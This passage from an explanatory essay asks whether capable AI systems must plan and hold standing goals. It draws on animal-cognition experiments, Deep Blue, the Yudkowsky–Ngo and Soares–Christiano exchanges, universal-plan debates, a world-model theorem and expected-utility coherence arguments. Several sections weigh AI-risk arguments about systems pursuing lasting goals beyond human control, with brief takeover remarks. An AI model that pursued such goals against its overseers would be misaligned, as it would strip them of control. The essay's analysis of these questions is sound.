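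This is good evidence that rats represent a route before they take it, but it doesn't show that they compare several routes. Earlier researchers had seen place-cell activity sweep ahead of an animal at a choice point, and suggested that the animal might be evaluating the alternatives. Pfeiffer and Foster's arena also had no barriers, so they could not tell whether the sequences would follow the best route around one. A later experiment, *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, found that sequences in the three seconds before an animal set off already differed depending on its destination. However, *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new routes without a working hippocampus when the goal stays in one place.

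### Jays that store breakfast

The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis have argued that foresight in the full sense is uniquely human. Their 2007 review, *The Evolution of Foresight*, held that people can imagine and prepare for virtually any specific future event, an ability they called mental time travel, and found no convincing evidence that other animals can. The related Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is that only humans can act for a need they don't currently feel. A rat looking for chocolate wouldn't contradict this hypothesis, because it presumably wants the chocolate now.

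Caroline Raby and her colleagues at Cambridge challenged that hypothesis in the same year with western scrub jays, which hide food and retrieve it later. According to Yong, eight jays lived in cages with three rooms in a row. In the evening they ate powdered pine nuts, which they could not store, and they had no food overnight. They spent two hours each morning in either the end room that always had breakfast or the one that never did. After three mornings in each room, the jays unexpectedly got whole nuts one evening and could hide them in either room.

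The jays hid an average of 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, according to *Time in mind*, a review of research on mental time travel. They had already eaten that evening. They had not been able to store food in these rooms earlier in the experiment, so no previous reward could have taught them where to put it. In a second experiment, one room always had peanuts for breakfast and the other had dog kibble. The jays tended to store in each room the food that it usually lacked.

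Sara Shettleworth, a specialist in animal cognition, suggested that the jays might tend to spread each kind of food evenly, which would protect their stores against thieves that raid only one kind and would not require planning for breakfast. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) tested her explanation against planning in a related species. Each bird visited three rooms in rotation and received two foods on alternate days. After nine days, a bird that expected both patterns to continue would store its food differently from one that was evening out supplies. One of the six birds tested stored its food as the planning explanation predicted, but the overall results fitted neither explanation and were best explained by individual birds' preferences for one food over the other, whatever the room. A simpler second experiment,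 in which food was either present or absent, also supported neither explanation. The task may still have been too hard, and one bird in the first experiment stored nothing, but the results make the original finding harder to interpret.

Suddendorf and Corballis also disputed the claim that scrub jays anticipate what they will want later. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* reports their argument that the birds had not preferred to store the food that would become more desirable. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a review of animal memory, calls the evidence for future planning in animals "highly controversial". It notes that Canada jays failed a test that scrub jays had passed, but it considers the strongest available evidence to be from corvids, the family that includes jays, crows and ravens.

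### Ravens and the value of a bottle cap

Because jays hide food in the wild, their success might come from an ability that evolved only for that purpose. *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) therefore tested ravens on two tasks that they don't perform in the wild: using a stone to get food out of a box, and exchanging a token with a human for food. Five hand-raised ravens took part, four in each task. After training, each bird chose from a tray that held the useful object and three useless ones, then had to wait 15 minutes before it could use the object it had taken.

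The ravens chose and used the stone successfully in 78.6% of trials. They chose the token 143 times out of 144 and exchanged 77.6% of the tokens they had taken. With a 17-hour overnight wait, they succeeded in about 89% of trials with the stone and 96% with the token. When the tray also held a small piece of food they could eat immediately, they still took the stone or token about 73% of the time to get a better reward 15 minutes later. When there was no wait for the better reward, they took the stone or token every time. The ravens also chose the useful object in all eight of their first trials, which Kabadayi and Osvath took as evidence that the birds had not just formed a habit during the tests.

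Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, showed that a simulated raven with no ability to look ahead could produce much the same results. His model learns how valuable an action is in a given situation, and also how valuable it is to be in that situation. After each action, it updates the action's value *v* by the rule

Δ*v* = α(*u*′ + *w*′ − *v*)

Here *u*′ is the inborn value of whatever comes next, such as food, *w*′ is its learned value, and α is the speed of learning. A similar rule updates the learned values. Dog trainers use the same process when they sound a clicker just before each treat, until the dog will work for the click.

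In the exchange task, the sight of the human acquires value because food follows, and picking up the token acquires value because the human then appears. Lind set α at 0.2, the large reward at 6, the small one at 2 and the starting value of each action at 1. If the human starts with no learned value and we ignore the small amount that the model subtracts for each action, the value of picking up the token reaches about 3.9 after ten training exchanges. After 35, the number the real ravens had, it is almost 6. Taking the small food is worth at most 2, so the simulated raven leaves it and takes the token. This looks like self-control, but the simulated raven doesn't predict the exchange.

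Lind's simulations matched the main patterns in the raven results and in an earlier experiment with apes, although they underestimated how well the ravens did with the stone. A simpler model, which learned only from immediate rewards, failed to match these patterns. The simulations show that these experiments can't distinguish planning from a policy that has learned which objects tend to lead to food, but they don't prove that ravens learn this way.

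A better test would make every tool valuable but only one of them useful next time. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) preregistered and ran such a test in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*. The team included researchers from both sides of the debate, including Suddendorf. Crows learned to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a platform and a hook with a food dispenser. They also learned, using only the tube, that a device they had seen would become available again later. In the test, a crow saw either the platform or the dispenser with meat inside. Five minutes later, in another compartment, it could choose one of the three tools, a ball or a bit of apple. Ten minutes after that, it got access to the device.

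Three of the four crows tested chose the right tool in nine, seven and seven trials out of ten, when chance would give two. The fourth chose it in three. A crow that simply took the most valuable object should have chosen the stick, which had recently earned the most food, so the results count against the simplest version of the associative explanation. But four birds is a small sample, and a crow could have remembered the device and picked the tool associated with it. Boeckle and colleagues accept that they can't completely rule out associative learning. They suggest removing or destroying the device in front of the crow before it chooses, to see whether it then takes the apple instead.

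Even if Suddendorf and Corballis are right that mental time travel is uniquely human, planning need not be. Imagining oneself at a particular future moment is one way to predict an action's results, but a rat can choose between two levers without doing this. Human planning does extend much further than that of other animals. *Time in mind* contrasts jays that may provide for the next day with people who imagine events decades away and share their plans through language.

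### A wasp and a spider

Some writers have made the opposite mistake and treated one rigid routine as proof that an animal can do nothing else. They often cite an experiment by the French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre. A digger wasp drags a cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes inside to inspect the burrow, then comes out to fetch the cricket. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. He repeated this forty times with the same result.

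Fabre later tried the same trick on another colony of the same species. After two or three repetitions, a wasp there dragged the cricket straight in without inspecting the burrow again. Yudkowsky and Soares recount this in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, and add that the version computer scientists know comes from an engineer's later retelling, which left out the wasps that changed their behaviour. The omission made the species look more mechanical than Fabre had found it. But skipping the inspection doesn't show that the wasp was planning. She may have learned from the failed attempts, or had a built-in rule for skipping steps when a routine keeps going wrong.

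*Portia* jumping spiders, which hunt other spiders, are a harder case. In the 1990s Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson let them look at prey from a raised platform. To reach the prey, a spider had to climb down, lose sight of it, and choose between two walkways, only one of which led to it. The spiders usually took the correct walkway, although they had never tried it before. Later work on how they scan a scene suggested that they might need only simple rules, such as following a continuous surface with their eyes and turning back at a gap. Even then, the spider would be choosing a route before taking it, with a brain small enough to fit on a pinhead. Birds also seem to need little experience to make detours. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* describes untrained chicks that got around a barrier by first moving away from what they wanted.

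### How Deep Blue chose a move

Researchers have to infer whether a rat or a crow is planning from its behaviour and neural activity. IBM's Deep Blue is a clearer case of planning, because its engineers wrote the procedure. The program generated legal moves, the replies to them, and so on. It scored the positions at the ends of these lines and worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose its best move.

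Suppose a chess program has two possible moves and scores positions in pawns. The first move wins a pawn, and the opponent's two possible replies lead to positions worth +1 and −2. The second gives up a pawn, but the replies lead several moves later to positions worth +0.5 and +2. The opponent will choose the reply that is worse for the program, so the first move is worth −2 and the second +0.5, and the program chooses to give up the pawn.

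Deep Blue got most of its strength from looking ahead in this way. Its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, reported that it examined more than 100 million positions a second on average in its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov. It scored positions by adding up thousands of features, such as the pieces each side had left, the safety of the kings and the arrangement of the pawns. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* still calls this scoring rule fairly simple, because Deep Blue had no neural network that had learned to judge how good a position was.

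When Deep Blue gave up a pawn against Kasparov in 1996, he could see no forced way for it to win the pawn back. He would have relied on a feeling that the better position was worth a pawn, and he assumed that the move could only be found by intuition. He later explained in an essay for *Time* magazine that Deep Blue had calculated all the way to recovering the pawn six moves later, so in its calculation the move sacrificed nothing.

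But Kasparov did identify a real weakness. For the rest of that match he avoided positions in which the computer could aim at something definite, such as winning a piece or attacking the king. He wrote that without such a target, the computer "drifts planlessly and gets into trouble". In those positions the important consequences lay further ahead than the program could search, and its scoring rule gave it too little guidance. Afterwards he thought he had a few years left before a computer would beat him in a match, but one did so little more than a year later.

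Deep Blue, not its engineers, did the planning in these games. IBM's engineers did not know which moves would beat Kasparov and could not have found them by themselves, whereas an engineer who designs a thermostat knows in advance when the heater should come on. But they built the search into the program, so Deep Blue doesn't show whether a trained neural network would come to plan without anyone programming it to.

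### How much do people plan?

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman raised a different doubt in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). AI researchers of the time often treated human action as the execution of a plan. Suchman argued that people mostly respond to circumstances as they arise, and use plans as resources rather than executing them like programs. Someone about to canoe down rapids may study the water and decide to keep left at one point and right at another. Once in the current, the canoeist relies on skill and reacts to the water. The plan helps by putting the canoeist in a good position to use that skill.

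She also filmed pairs of people trying to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. Its designers had given it a plan for each copying job, and it treated what people did as steps in that plan. It could detect little more than which buttons they pressed and whether they had moved a cover or a sheet of paper. When people misunderstood an instruction and did something else, the system often failed to detect the mistake and carried on as if they were following the plan, and the people couldn't tell what had gone wrong.

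If Suchman is right, AI researchers of her time were mistaken about how people act, and a machine that strictly followed a complete plan would be unlike the people it was meant to resemble. Her argument doesn't show that people never plan, and she didn't claim it does. Improvisation can also involve planning. Deep Blue searched again after each of its opponent's moves instead of committing to a complete game in advance. But the canoeist probably reacts to the current too quickly to compare predicted outcomes, so even in people, much successful action towards a distant goal may come from a learned policy.

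### Planners with and without bodies

Planning is not unique to humans. Deep Blue alone shows this, and the devaluation experiments are strong evidence that rats plan at least one step ahead, whatever researchers conclude about ravens. Planning therefore doesn't require human language, human emotions, or a human kind of brain. Someone who expects an advanced AI system to plan still needs evidence about that system, but is not necessarily projecting a human trait onto it.

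The animal evidence is much less useful for predicting whether an AI system would have standing goals. Every animal in these experiments is an evolved organism that has to eat, and most of the experimenters used food to motivate it. A jay's foresight serves a need for food that it had before the experiment and will still have afterwards, so the experiments do not answer Drexler's objection that lasting goals of this kind come from evolution rather than from intelligence. Deep Blue had no such need, and its goal of winning ended with the game.

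## Why would reaching difficult outcomes require planning?

Rats, crows and chess programs can plan, but an AI system could do without that ability. The main argument that capable systems will plan is based on what it takes to reach difficult outcomes, regardless of what kind of system does the work. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in September 2021 in a long written conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who doubted much of it.

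### The search argument

The argument starts from the complexity of the world. An outcome can be easy to state, such as a bridge across a particular river, but require a long and intricate list of actions. Soil, steel, weather and permits all affect whether the bridge stands, and a list that works for one river fails at the next. Nearly all possible lists produce no bridge. So anything that reliably gets bridges built across many rivers must have some way of finding the rare lists that work. Yudkowsky describes this as a search for inputs to the world that lead to a given result.

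One of Yudkowsky's examples is a person looking for food. In a city they walk to a shop, and on an empty coast they dig for shellfish. The muscle movements have almost nothing in common, but both end in a meal. Yudkowsky infers that something in the person is, in effect, searching for movements that end in food.

An obvious alternative to planning is to follow rules. People often give an official a book of regulations because they don't trust the official to pursue a goal honestly. The people who write the regulations still have to search in advance for actions that will have the result they want, but the official only has to obey. Yudkowsky thinks that a rulebook as effective as a competent person with a goal would need an unmanageable number of rules, because it would have to cover every situation that might arise.

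In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly compare a driver who memorises turns with one who learns a street map. In a town with 30 places worth visiting, the first driver has to memorise 870 routes, one in each direction between every pair of places. If a bridge closes, every memorised route that crosses it becomes useless, but the second driver can mark the closure on the map and find another way.

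They think that the change from memorised responses to planning can be gradual. They suggest that a beaver whose first twigs break may come to expect similar twigs to break and fetch different ones, though they admit that they are speculating and aren't beaver experts. They also argue that a little flexibility must already be useful to a mouse. If it helped only at the human level, evolution would have left the mouse with a brain the size of a spider's, which uses less energy.

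Much depends on the words "in effect". Yudkowsky granted that a cat may not be searching for anything when it pounces. Each missed mouse changes its brain a little, and the next time the changed brain responds directly to what the cat sees. Natural selection shaped its ancestors' brains in a similar way. He counts all of this as search, spread over the cat's brain, its past and the history of its species. That may well explain why the cat's movements keep ending at the mouse, but it is weaker than the planning claim, because a cat that worked entirely this way would steer by a learned policy without comparing predicted outcomes.

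Yudkowsky also told Ngo that very little is necessary in every possible design. His claim is about what developers are likely to build first. A difficult task contains many subproblems, and he expects training to find a general pattern that solves all of them sooner than it finds a separate trick for each. He compared this to training a system to drive red cars, which will almost certainly produce one that can drive blue cars too. He allowed that someone might build a superhuman theorem prover that was not much of an agent. So even on his view, reaching difficult outcomes doesn't strictly require a system to plan when it acts, though he expects planning by default.

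### Long tasks and wanting

In 2023 Soares extended the argument to long projects. Language models at the time did poorly at large engineering projects and at writing a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing, and they showed little sign of wanting anything. He claimed these two facts were more or less the same.

Soares defined wanting by behaviour, in much the same terms as the steering claim. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start talking about its goals, whatever was going on inside it. A long project runs into many surprises, and a system that changed its target after each one would not reach its original target. Anything that completes such projects must therefore keep returning to the same target, which is what Soares means by wanting.

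Soares said this seemed almost tautological to him. The argument supports the steering claim well for any system that finishes long projects in an unpredictable world. It is much weaker evidence about whether the system will still pursue the target after the project ends.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano pressed this point in reply, arguing that a system that is good at answering "Which action would produce the most X?" may be just as good at answering the same question about Y. If so, people can control what it "wants" by changing the question. He said that arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to do that. He thought Soares had shown that long tasks involve wanting in one sense, but that readers could easily think he had shown it in another.

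Soares had also argued that the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out a full plan in advance. Suppose a biologist wants to plan ten experiments in a row, each with three possible results, and the best next experiment depends on all the results so far. A complete plan would have to cover 3^10 = 59,049 sequences of results. It is much easier to keep the biologist in the laboratory to choose the next experiment after each result. One reader answered that a user could likewise ask a question-answering system for the best next step each time something new happened. The user and the system would then finish the project together, although neither the system nor any single answer need involve a lasting aim.

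### Ngo's reply

Ngo agreed that reasoning about consequences is valuable because the world is complicated. He doubted that the ability to solve hard problems comes with the kind of goal pursuit seen in people, which he attributed to specific evolutionary causes. Human ancestors had to spend their days surviving, not solving mathematical problems, and they lived in groups that rewarded those who gained power. They also faced what he called a genetic bottleneck. Genes pass on little of what parents know about the world, so each child has to learn most of it again, which favours general ways of learning and acting. A neural network trained on mathematics or science is under far less of this pressure.

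He suspected that people assume separate abilities must go together because they have only seen them together. Yudkowsky agreed that this can happen. Someone who knew nothing about eyes, ears or the brain areas that serve them might assume that any thinking being must both see and hear.

Ngo also holds that agency comes in degrees. In an earlier essay he divided it into abilities that include considering long sequences of actions, judging them by their outcomes, caring about effects that are large or far in the future, and adapting to changing circumstances. A system can have a lot of one ability and little of another. A route planner, for example, compares outcomes but doesn't consider anything beyond the journey. In the conversation, Ngo imagined an AI scientist trained on experiments that last a few hours or days. It might reason very well about the data and still lose track of its task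 after a week, because nobody had trained it to remember things that long.

Yudkowsky replied that abilities often extend beyond the conditions of training. By his recollection, researchers had trained one language model with a window of about 380 tokens, or pieces of text, and found that it still worked with about 4,000. Ngo did not find this tenfold extension surprising. Yudkowsky's larger example was human evolution. Selection favoured people who chipped better handaxes and outwitted their rivals, and the same genes later enabled people to build nuclear reactors, which had played no part in that selection.

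That example shows that selection for one set of tasks can produce abilities that are useful far beyond those tasks. It doesn't settle the dispute about AI training, because the bottleneck and the social rivalry were both present when those abilities developed. Ngo's reply weakens the standing-goal claim most, since the causes he lists explain why people have ambitions that outlast any particular task. It barely weakens the search argument, because a machine with no evolutionary past still has to find one of the rare lists of actions that produce a bridge.

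### A robot with ten billion instructions

A small example shows how quickly the number of rules can grow. A robot moves across a floor of 10 by 10 cells, one cell at a time, in any of four directions. Twenty particular cells may each be blocked or free, and the robot can see which are free. It may have to go from any cell to any other.

One way to control the robot is with a table that lists every situation and the right move in it. Twenty cells that are each either free or blocked can be arranged in 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways. For each arrangement there are 100 possible positions for the robot and 100 possible targets, so the table has

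2^20 × 100 × 100 = 10,485,760,000

entries, or about 10.5 billion. About a fifth of them describe impossible cases, such as a robot standing inside an obstacle, but leaving those out makes little difference.

The robot can instead plan with a breadth-first search, using the floor plan as its world model. It marks every free cell it could reach in one move, then every further cell it could reach in two, and so on until it marks the target. Then it traces the route back and takes the first step. The search never visits a cell twice, so it visits at most 100 cells.

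At this size the table would still fit on a phone. Two bits are enough to record one of four directions, so the whole table would take up about 2.6 gigabytes. But every additional cell that might contain an obstacle doubles the table's size. With 40 such cells, it has about 1.1 × 10^16 entries and takes up some 2,700 terabytes. If all 100 cells are uncertain, it has about 1.3 × 10^34 entries, while the search still visits no more than 100 cells.

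Somebody also has to fill in the table. A single search outwards from the target finds the right move from every cell, so filling the original table takes one search for each arrangement and target, or about 105 million searches. The finished table is a kind of amortised policy, since it stores the results of those searches for reuse.

There are two ways to avoid both the table and the search. A robot with unlimited time could wander at random, since on a finite floor it will eventually reach any accessible cell. This works only because steps carry no penalty and the robot can undo all of them. A compact rule might also replace many table entries, as a neural network trained as a policy does. For example, the rule "if the target is in the next cell, step onto it" is right wherever the obstacles are.

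### Universal plans

AI researchers argued about such tables in the late 1980s. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed replacing separate plans with a single "universal plan" that represents all of them compactly. What happens around the robot determines which part of the plan it carries out, so the plan can cope even with sabotage. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* defines a universal plan as a function from states to actions, which makes it a policy. Schoppers still relied on planning, because a planning program built his universal plans in advance from descriptions of what each action does.

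Ginsberg (1989) objected in *Universal Planning* that the table must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain. Even ignoring the effort of filling it in, he thought the table's size made the approach unlikely to work for interesting problems. An agent in an uncertain world has "to look, to think, and only then to leap". Like the grid example, his argument relies on counting, not on any unproved assumption about which problems are hard for computers.

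The Winter 1989 issue of *AI Magazine* printed Ginsberg's attack on universal plans with replies from David Chapman and Marcel Schoppers, and Ginsberg's answer to both. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman described a program called Blockhead that efficiently solved the "fruitcake problem", Ginsberg's example of something universal plans could not feasibly do. Chapman denied that systems like his were even approximate universal plans. Ginsberg had noted that most researchers in this camp expected only to approximate a universal plan, while Schoppers seemed to think a completely accurate one was possible.

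Schoppers called his reply a defence of "reaction plans as caches" (a cache is a store of results worked out earlier). According to *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (2000), his defence relied largely on the fact that planning problems have structure. The grid has structure too. An obstacle in a far corner rarely affects the best move, so a good rule can ignore it and cover a huge number of entries at once. Counting entries gives the size of a table that lists every case separately, but real problems often don't require such a table.

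Structure doesn't always help enough. *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* also proves that universal plans can't in general be small, fast and complete (able to solve every problem that has a solution) unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The polynomial hierarchy is a series of classes of increasingly hard problems. Most theorists think it unlikely to collapse, which would make all the classes above a certain level the same. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* found that giving up either smallness or speed removes the difficulty. The robot can use the giant table if size is unlimited, or run a full search before every step if time is unlimited, though a "universal plan" that runs such a search is a planner.

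The dispute therefore supports a limited version of Yudkowsky's argument. A system that has to handle many different situations can think when it acts, store an enormous number of answers, or exploit regularities in its problems. A policy that exploits regularities may not plan, but it has to reflect something about how the world works.

### A theorem about world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently general agent must contain approximate knowledge of how its environment behaves. Anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can recover this knowledge. The result goes against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to it without any internal representation.

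The theorem applies to simple environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can always see which state it is in. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other, so no change is irreversible.

The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal can require the agent to reach a certain state immediately, at the next step or eventually, and it can combine several such requirements in sequence or as alternatives. For example, Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

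The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have, where δ is its failure rate. The theorem assumes nothing about how developers built or trained the agent, and it doesn't require the agent to have consistent preferences. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can obtain an estimate whose error is at most

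√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose a transition has a probability of 0.8, and an agent has a failure rate of 0.1 on goals up to depth 101. The bound is √(0.32/90), or about 0.06. Raising the failure rate to 0.5 increases the bound only to 0.08, while extending the depth to 1,001 at the original failure rate lowers it to about 0.02. So even an agent that fails often must reflect its environment accurately if it can pursue long enough sequences of subgoals. The exception is rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the first agent's bound is about 0.015, which exceeds the probability itself, so the agent need not reflect whether the transition ever happens.

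The observer gets the estimate by offering the agent choices. Suppose a sticky door opens 80% of the time when a robot pushes it, and the observer doesn't know this. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways:

- ring a bell, then push the closed door on ten occasions and have it open at most *r* times;
- flash a lamp, then push the closed door on ten occasions and have it open more than *r* times.

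The robot's first action shows which alternative it is pursuing. When *r* is 7, the first alternative has probability 0.32 and the second 0.68, so a robot that chooses optimally flashes the lamp. When *r* is 8, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, so it rings the bell. The observer tries each value of *r*, sees the robot switch at 8 out of 10, and concludes that the door opens about 80% of the time. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise. The same procedure works for every action in every state and doesn't require the observer to look inside the robot.

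Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The procedure's estimates were still accurate on average, and they improved at about the rate the theorem would suggest as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem does not apply to agents that only have to look one step ahead. If such a robot needs a door open at the next step, it only has to know that pushing is more likely to work than pulling. It will push whether pushing works 80% of the time or 60%. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the size of any particular transition probability. Longer goals reveal it because they let an observer compare the door's chance of opening with a count, such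 as eight openings in ten tries.

The original proof covered only agents that always respond in the same way to the same history and goal, and that see the whole state of their environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both restrictions, provided that the failure rate is below one half. Without this limit, a robot could toss a coin to choose between the bell and the lamp. It would choose the better alternative half the time, which is enough for a failure rate of one half, and the observer would learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes also proved, for agents that don't randomise, that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, whereas the original proof used goals that combined a vast number of sequences.

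Cifuentes points out that, oddly, the theorem extended to hidden states can apply even to an agent that cannot tell any state from any other. Because it has unlimited time, such an agent can satisfy the goals in the proof by choosing its first action correctly and then moving at random, like the robot wandering across the grid. It may even achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it would not need to know the underlying world. The result might no longer hold if speed mattered.

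### From steering to a standing goal

The theorem covers agents that do well at many goals, most of them with several steps, so it doesn't show that a thermostat, which steers toward a single temperature band, has a world model. Richens and colleagues stress that an observer needs to see how an agent acts on multiple goals to determine how its environment works. A machine that does one job well, even a difficult one, may have learned very little about its surroundings. The case for a world model becomes stronger as the same system handles more kinds of work.

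A system can have a world model without planning. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. A gigantic table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem. An observer could extract a model from the table by offering it the bell and the lamp, even though the table only stores answers. The extracted model is not quite a world model in the usual sense, because the system itself may be unable to make predictions from it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous, and that people can regard even an action policy as containing one implicitly.

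The theorem does make planning more likely in practice. Someone with an accurate model of an environment can use it to find good actions for any well-defined goal, without more experience of that environment. If a network has to learn the information in such a model anyway, a small search mechanism could replace an immense number of separate responses. This is a reason to look for planning in capable networks, but only examining a particular network can show whether it plans.

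A system can plan without a standing goal, as the route planner does. Yudkowsky and Ngo discussed a system that produces plans for whatever hypothetical situation it receives. Yudkowsky agreed that it would differ from a system that pursues goals in its real situation, and that it might be somewhat safer. But he thought the difference could be as small as one line of code, because a user could give the system the real situation and then carry out the plan. The system would therefore be dangerous in the hands of a careless or malicious user, but the goal would still come from the user.

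Each agent in the theorem also gets its goal from outside, as an input along with the history so far, and has to do well whatever the goal is. An agent that kept pursuing its own aim when given a different one would do badly on many goals and might not meet the theorem's conditions. If the maintenance robot meets them, it will repair the machine when asked to, and take the same machine apart just as competently when asked to do that instead.

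## Do theorems about rational choice show that capable systems must pursue goals?

Like the search argument, coherence arguments are meant to justify expecting goals in any capable system, whatever its origins. If a system's choices conflict in certain ways, a series of trades can leave it worse off for certain, even though it accepts each trade willingly. A very capable system presumably wouldn't let that happen, so its choices must be consistent. According to these arguments, a system with consistent choices is maximising something and therefore has a goal. Bales and colleagues list coherence arguments as a reason to expect goals, separate from the claim that goals are useful for complex tasks.

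### Paying to go in circles

In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. This person starts with a mushroom slice and a dollar, and will pay a cent to swap any slice for one they prefer. They pay a cent for pineapple, another for onion and a third for mushroom, which leaves them with a mushroom slice again and 97 cents. After 99 trades they have a mushroom slice and one cent.

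Philosophers call this a money pump. The person has followed a dominated strategy, meaning another available strategy (here, refusing every trade) is better in some respect they care about and worse in none. No scores for the three toppings can match these preferences, because mushroom would have to score higher than itself. Any consistent ranking stops the pump. For example, someone who ranks onion first, pineapple second and mushroom last pays two cents and then keeps the onion slice.

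The same reasoning applies to quantities. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. An administrator who pays for the transplant and turns down the machine could have saved two more lives and spent $900,000 less by doing the opposite. To avoid all such mistakes, he has to act roughly as though he had a consistent price for a life, even if he finds the idea offensive and never thinks of a figure.

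The example assumes that the administrator wants to save lives. Arbital acknowledges that logic alone can't show he must want this, and that the result concerns his outward behaviour rather than his psychology.

### The expected-utility theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem in this area in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. Suppose an agent values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. Someone offers to take the agent's apple, toss a fair coin, and give it an orange for heads or three plums for tails. The expected utility of the offer is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. Keeping the apple is worth 1, so an agent that maximises expected utility accepts.

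The theorem doesn't start from numbers like these. It starts from an agent's preferences between lotteries, and asks whether they satisfy four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
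- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting Z instead.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when the chance of X is high enough, but not when it is low enough.

If, and only if, the preferences satisfy all four axioms, we can give each outcome a utility such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, describes the theorem as a way to summarise choices compactly. Ten outcomes can be combined into infinitely many lotteries, but ten utilities are enough to determine how the agent would choose between any two of them.

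People often violate independence. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires

*u*($1m) > 0.10 *u*($5m) + 0.89 *u*($1m), or 0.11 *u*($1m) > 0.10 *u*($5m).

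The second choice requires 0.10 *u*($5m) > 0.11 *u*($1m), so no utilities fit both choices. The model may owe something to earlier thinking about human decisions, but it doesn't describe people very well.

### A utility function for any behaviour

In 2018 Shah argued that we cannot predict how an AI system will behave from the theorem alone, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, suppose a robot does nothing but twitch its arm, first left and then right. If a utility function assigns 1 to that sequence of twitches and 0 to any other, the robot always gets the highest utility available, so it is a perfect maximiser of that function.

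The same construction works for any policy. Let *u*(*h*) = 1 if *h* is a complete history that the policy could produce, and 0 otherwise. Even if chance affects what happens, the policy always gets 1, and no other policy can do better. The pizza buyer also maximises utility if utility is 1 for the history in which they pay three cents and end up with mushroom.

People do care about histories, so this is less of a cheat than it may seem. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who pays to go to Paris and then pays to come back. The traveller ends up poorer and in the same place, but if they wanted to spend a few days in Paris, the airline hasn't exploited them.

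The theorem rules out more behavior if utility depends only on the final outcome. If the pizza buyer cares only about the slice and the money they have at the end, paying three cents to end up with the same slice can't be the best strategy. But that restriction is an extra assumption about the agent. Shah accepts that there may be good reasons to make it. He also thinks people probably will build goal-directed systems, and denies only that the theorem shows this.

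*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but argues that it misses a connection between the axioms and goals. It suggests that a system is goal-directed if our best model of it is as an optimiser. Shah replied that many people's best model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, and that his own relatives often anthropomorphise theirs, but that this is no reason to fear that laptops will take over the world. His critic answered that a mouse would also count as goal-directed without being dangerous, because the danger depends on how powerful an optimiser the best model describes. The laptop is still a problem for the definition, since a system could stop counting as goal-directed just because its owner learned how it worked.

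### Agents that can't compare everything

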